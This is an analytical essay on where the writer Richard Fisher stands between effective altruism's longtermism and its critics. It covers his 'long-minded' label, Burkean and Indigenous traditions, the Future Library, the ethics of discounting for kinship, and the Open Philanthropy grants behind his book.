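He wrote a BBC glossary, *The A-Z of AI: 30 terms you need to understand artificial intelligence*. It is the only article about AI among the 19 entries under "More writing" on his website, which are much more often about geology, time and the environment. His 2020 article on the hinge of history includes a few paragraphs about AI and lock-in. He attributes the argument to "a number of serious researchers" and notes that not everyone accepts it. The headline about automation was about jobs rather than survival.

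In his published articles and interviews, Fisher has not given his own estimate of the risk from AI or said whether he thinks it is more dangerous than climate change. Neither topic appears in the chapter titles of his FUTURES interview. He may have said more about AI in the podcasts that are available only as audio.

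## Where does he stand between effective altruism and its critics?

Fisher gave his fullest answer in March 2023, the month his book came out, in an essay for the American news site Vox, *To make the present feel more meaningful, think beyond it* (2023). He said writing the book had taught him that "I'm not a longtermist. But nor am I a neartermist either." Within effective altruism, neartermists give priority to people and animals alive now or soon, for example by fighting disease in poor countries or campaigning against factory farming. Fisher objects to the idea that everyone must be one or the other.

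Fisher sums up the longtermists' case in three premises: people not yet born count morally, there may be very many of them, and our actions now can help or harm them. This is a fair summary, since MacAskill gives the same three in the same order in *Longtermism*, a short introduction on his website. MacAskill supports the third with the example of extinction. Most long-run effects are hard to foresee, but if humanity dies out, we know there will be no future people.

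Effective altruists rank causes by how important, neglected and tractable they are. Critics fear that with this method, 100 trillion or more hypothetical people will always outweigh the 8 billion alive today. Fisher reports their worry about "a form of mathematical blackmail" that excuses neglect of the present, or even fanatical acts to prevent some very unlikely disaster.

The philosopher Alice Crary made this charge a few weeks later in "The toxic ideology of longtermism", published in *Radical Philosophy*. She argues that longtermism "diverts attention from current misery" and leaves harmful economic structures unexamined. Her main example is climate change. MacAskill and Ord ask whether warming could end humanity or would "only" kill billions, and treat rogue AI and engineered diseases as more urgent.

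MacAskill had already defended longtermism in *The Case for Longtermism* (New York Times, 2022). He sees a "remarkable overlap" between what is best for people now and what is best for posterity. Air pollution from fossil fuels kills millions of people every year, so giving up fossil fuels helps both groups. He says the same of preventing pandemics and nuclear war and of controlling AI. Fisher adds two more longtermist replies, that weaker versions of the view demand far less and that if the world ended, people alive at the time would suffer first.

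These replies answer the charge of neglect better than they answer Crary's deeper objection. She thinks anyone who compares total wellbeing from a detached, "god's eye" position will miss injustice, because injustice depends on who did what to whom. Her objection applies equally to a modest longtermist who uses the same method. Fisher also dislikes the method, which he calls "god-like", but he does not condemn the people who use it. He describes himself as "a writer, not a philosopher or an EA" and leaves others to decide whether his approach is compatible with theirs.

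### Why "long-minded"?

Fisher used to be happy to use the word "long-termist". His newsletter, now The Long View: A Field Guide, was once called The Long-termist's Field Guide. The Long Now Foundation noted at the time that his glossary treated Oxford longtermism as only one meaning of "long", alongside others such as the *longue durée*, French historians' term for slow change over centuries.

In Resilience's *A lexicon of time* (2023), the futurist Andrew Curry explained that Fisher now says "long-minded" instead of "long-termist" because effective altruists had "captured" the earlier word. "Captured" is Curry's wording, and Fisher may have put the complaint more mildly.

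Curry also quotes Fisher, who defines being long-minded as "stepping back and seeing where we sit on time's long arc", which involves learning from history and staying aware of how our actions affect the future. The opposite is to be "time-blinkered", or short-termist from habit without noticing. This definition of long-mindedness does not rank the future above the present, and Fisher pairs it with deliberate attention to the present, in an emergency or to enjoy life, which he calls "a positive form of short-termism".

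Fisher uses "long-minded" in two ways. In his article for the Intergenerational Foundation, he uses it broadly, to cover longtermists as well as Zoroastrians who keep a sacred flame burning and Shinto followers who have been rebuilding the same shrine for over 1,300 years. In part of the Vox essay, he uses it more narrowly, for people who would call themselves neither longtermist nor neartermist. MacAskill is long-minded only in the broad sense, so it is hard to tell whether Fisher is proposing an alternative to longtermism or a broader category that includes it.

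The two articles also differ on how new longtermism is. For the Intergenerational Foundation, Fisher wrote that it "promises a novel way of seeing our ethical priorities". In Vox, he calls it a modern variant of a much older principle. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who co-wrote parts of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, had suggested the name "Burkean longtermism" for an ethics that links generations. Fisher thinks the name wrongly treats the older principle as a form of longtermism.

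### A partnership with the dead and the unborn

The name Aschenbrenner chose refers to Edmund Burke, the politician who wrote in 1790 that society is a partnership between the living, the dead and those yet to be born. Fisher likes this view because it starts from relationships rather than a sum of wellbeing. He finds the same feeling in John Stuart Mill, who told Parliament in 1866 that the world is lent to us and that we must pass it on "with interest".

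He gives the Seventh Generation principle, usually traced to the Great Law of the Iroquois Confederacy, as an older example. Most people take it to mean that decisions should benefit the next seven generations. Fisher notes that some Native American scholars read it as respect for the seven generations from your great-grandfather to your great-grandchild. On that reading, the principle extends only three generations ahead, to people you might live to meet.

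Fisher also interviewed Cecil Abungu, a researcher who wanted to dispel a myth in twentieth-century Western philosophy that traditional African communities had no conception of the future. Abungu's team has collected examples from countries including Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana, South Africa and Uganda. He told Fisher that many communities had words for the very long-term future, and that many had proverbs about considering those who come later.

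Proverbs show that people had the idea but not how far they acted on it. Abungu's example of the Meru people of Kenya is better evidence because it describes behaviour. Each year young Meru men raided a neighbouring community's cattle, partly out of need and partly as a pastime. They left some animals behind so that the next generation could go raiding and win the same status. The example is less flattering than Fisher's others because the raiders were considerate to their own successors but not to the people who owned the cattle.

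In the 1990s the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau campaigned for a Bill of Rights for future generations everywhere. It would have made living people trustees with a duty to prevent irreversible harm to life on Earth. One supporter built a wooden boat in France and sailed it to New York to deliver a barrel of petitions to the United Nations.

Fisher's favourite example is the Future Library, created by the Scottish artist Katie Paterson. Each year a writer hands over a manuscript for publication in 2114, on paper from trees now growing in a forest outside Oslo. Fisher attended the 2022 ceremony, where the writers were Tsitsi Dangarembga and Karl Ove Knausgaard. Between 200 and 300 people came, some walking dogs or carrying children on their shoulders. Almost certainly no adult there will read the books, but the people Fisher met found the morning itself meaningful and didn't think of this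 as a sacrifice.

In both Vox and his Psyche guide, Fisher says we should leave future generations with choice. This fits awkwardly with Burke, who attacked the French Revolution and thought that a generation should not casually discard what it had inherited, because giving past generations a say may leave future ones with fewer options. Fisher wants "humility, democracy, and pluralism" to guide the long view, but he gives no rule for deciding which inheritances to keep.

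The legacy of choice doesn't separate Fisher from longtermists either. According to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Longtermism*, MacAskill's own advice for acting under uncertainty includes "building up options".

### Does caring about the future cost the present anything?

Fisher ends the Vox essay by saying that long-mindedness "needn't involve making a choice" between the near term and the long term. People can care about both malaria and the year 2200, but his claim does not hold for money, because a funder cannot spend the same dollar on both. Coefficient Giving, a large EA funder, has set aside $175 million in 2026 for programmes recommended by GiveWell, which looks for highly effective ways to help people in need now. It also funds work to protect the long-term future.

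Climate policy raises the problem on a larger scale. Mogensen (2019), in *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive Delta?*, a talk at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, asked whether rich countries should cut emissions to help future people in poor countries or help the poor people who live there today. He cited Bjørn Lomborg, a well-known critic of climate policy, who calculated that the cost to rich countries of complying with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, would have paid for basic health care, education, water and sanitation for everyone in the developing world. As MacAskill points out, cutting emissions also saves lives now by reducing air pollution, which makes the conflict smaller, but some of it remains.

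Several of Fisher's own examples require people to give something up. A Meru raider who leaves cattle behind goes home with fewer. Mill's "interest" has to come from people who consume less than they could. Fisher would like philosophers to explore how longtermism fits with "temporal virtues", which he says include temperance. Visitors to the Future Library give up little more than a Sunday morning, so their good mood is weak evidence of how they would react to a higher tax.

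Fisher is right, however, that the conflict need not be severe. In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener cites $68 billion in American aid to Ukraine early in the war, and estimates that the world was spending between $10 million and $50 million a year on reducing existential risks from AI. Ten times the higher amount would have been less than 1 percent of the aid. When a society spends so little on a long-term problem, it can do much more without hurting people alive today. People who accept strong longtermism face the hard choices, because they have no obvious point at which to stop.

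### Does concern based on kinship fade?

Fisher wrote for the Intergenerational Foundation that long-mindedness should be "grounded in the relationships we hold today and with our predecessors". But relationships weaken with distance, so if they are the reason to care about future people, people born in 2500 would seem to matter less than people born in 2100.

Mogensen calls this "discounting for kinship". Suppose you give a living stranger's welfare a weight of 1 and your child's a weight of 10. Your grandchild might get 6, your great-grandchild 4, and so on. Derek Parfit pointed out that the weight should never fall below 1, because a remote descendant matters at least as much to you as a stranger does.

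Economists often discount the future at a constant annual rate, which has no such floor. At 1.5 percent a year, the rate the climate economist William Nordhaus uses, the welfare of someone living 500 years from now counts for 1/1,710 of the same welfare today. To justify that by kinship, you would have to value one living relative more than 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen thinks this would take "an excessive degree of clan loyalty".

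So kinship allows Fisher to care somewhat less about remote generations, but the reduction is too small for him to avoid strong longtermism. He mentions 100 trillion future people and 8 billion living ones. Even if each living person counted ten times as much as a future one, future people would still outweigh living people by 1,250 to 1. Riedener makes the same objection with much larger populations.

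The floor is also a problem for Fisher because it comes from ordinary concern for strangers, not from kinship. MacAskill's example is nuclear waste, which we store carefully, even though it would take centuries to leak, because it would be wrong to poison whoever is alive then, related to us or not. Over such periods, Fisher needs the same impartial concern that longtermists start from.

Burke may offer a partial solution, since his partnership is between whole generations and not between members of one family. Mogensen (2022) suggests in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, the published version of his argument, that kinship is a better guide when humanity decides as a group, as it does on climate change. In his talk, he imagined two mothers whose sons are drowning alongside a stranger. Neither mother can save anyone alone, but together they can save two people. As a pair, they have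 a special reason to save both boys, even though neither mother has a special reason to prefer the other's son to the stranger. In the same way, everyone alive today might have a shared reason to favour the world's next generation. But they would then have less reason to favour later ones, and Fisher never says whether he accepts that.

Philosophers close to Fisher's subject disagree about whether we should care less about people who live further in the future. Simon Caney, whose work on political rights for future people Fisher mentions with approval, argues that what people are owed does not depend on when they live. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, argue that concern for future wellbeing should decline over time, partly because of special duties. Both were at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential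 Risk, so people who study extinction can hold this view. Beard also wrote for Fisher's Deep Civilisation season.

Riedener offers a different reason to care less about people living tens of thousands of years from now. He says we have almost no idea what their lives will be like. He compares acting for their sake to the life of Leah, an imaginary Zen teacher who admits to herself that she has never felt the clarity she praises. In both cases, people serve a value they do not really appreciate. He also argues that helping people so far in the future adds less meaning to our lives than helping our contemporaries.

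This may challenge Fisher's claim that a longer view makes the present more meaningful, but mainly over very long periods. Riedener's "contemporaries" include people living in roughly the next couple of hundred years, such as the Future Library's readers in 2114. Most of Fisher's evidence that people find meaning in helping future generations comes from that range, so it may not hold for the million-year periods he also likes to talk about.

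### Which step does he reject?

In Guernsey in 2024, Fisher used the longtermists' argument that future people could number in the trillions, according to a local news report. The reporter did not write that Fisher concluded those people should come first.

This is consistent. Riedener points out that strong longtermism needs a further premise, which MacAskill leaves out of his 2022 book. The premise is that when we can expect to affect enormous numbers of people, doing so overrides almost everything else, including promises and loyalty to friends. Someone can accept all three premises in Fisher's summary and reject that one.

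Fisher does not say that he rejects this step. His emphasis on relationships suggests that he might instead deny that everyone counts equally regardless of when they live, but kinship alone cannot block the conclusion. His dislike of "calculation" is more useful here, because it gives him a reason not to base the decision on numbers.

That puts Fisher closer to moderate longtermists than his choice of label suggests. He is a longtermist by the definition on MacAskill's website, which describes longtermism as the view that "we should be doing much more to protect future generations".

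### Money from Open Philanthropy

Fisher disclosed in the Vox essay that Open Philanthropy (called Coefficient Giving since November 2025) had made two career-development grants that supported *The Long View*. The money went directly to the book's research assistant and international publicist.

Open Philanthropy recorded a $45,000 grant for a publicity assistant and described the book as "featuring longtermism". The grant was part of its work to build the community of people trying to reduce global catastrophic risks. One of its movement-building teams said it aimed to "grow and support the pool of people" able to work on longtermist projects. Open Philanthropy therefore probably expected the book to bring new people to these ideas.

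This gave Fisher a reason to stay on good terms with the movement. He was not paid directly, but he gained from the help, and a research assistant can influence what goes into a book, which a publicist usually cannot. But he told readers about the grants in the same essay in which he said he was not a longtermist and repeated the critics' harshest charges. None of this suggests that the funder had a say over the text. The grants are still a reason to check his descriptions of longtermism against other people's, and his summary of its premises holds up well.

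### How readers placed him

Some readers saw little difference between Fisher and the movement. In *The good ancestor*, a review in New Zealand's The Listener, Meduna (2023) wrote that the book's focus was "the growing philosophical movement of longtermism". But she used the word for long-term thinking in general, as the Converging Dialogues description does, and applied it to religious ritual, indigenous cultures and the arts. She ended by saying that Fisher's focus was "cathedral thinking", which means starting projects that later generations will finish.

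The BBC may have added to the confusion in August 2022, when Fisher still worked there, by publishing an introduction to longtermism on BBC Future, but MacAskill wrote it.

A contributor to effective altruism's main online forum welcomed Fisher's Vox essay as a broader, more pluralist longtermism, and was glad that it did not dwell on longtermism's most extreme conclusions. The contributor saw Fisher as a friendly reformer. This is reasonable, since the essay invites longtermists to think about virtue, but the contributor overlooks his statement that he is not a longtermist.

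In Resilience, Curry read the same essay as a rebuke to effective altruists for a basic tenet of theirs, that "we can't help future generations if we're busy helping present generations." Few effective altruists would recognise that as their view. MacAskill had argued in the New York Times seven months earlier that helping one overlaps with helping the other, and Fisher himself wrote only of an "apparently zero-sum framing".
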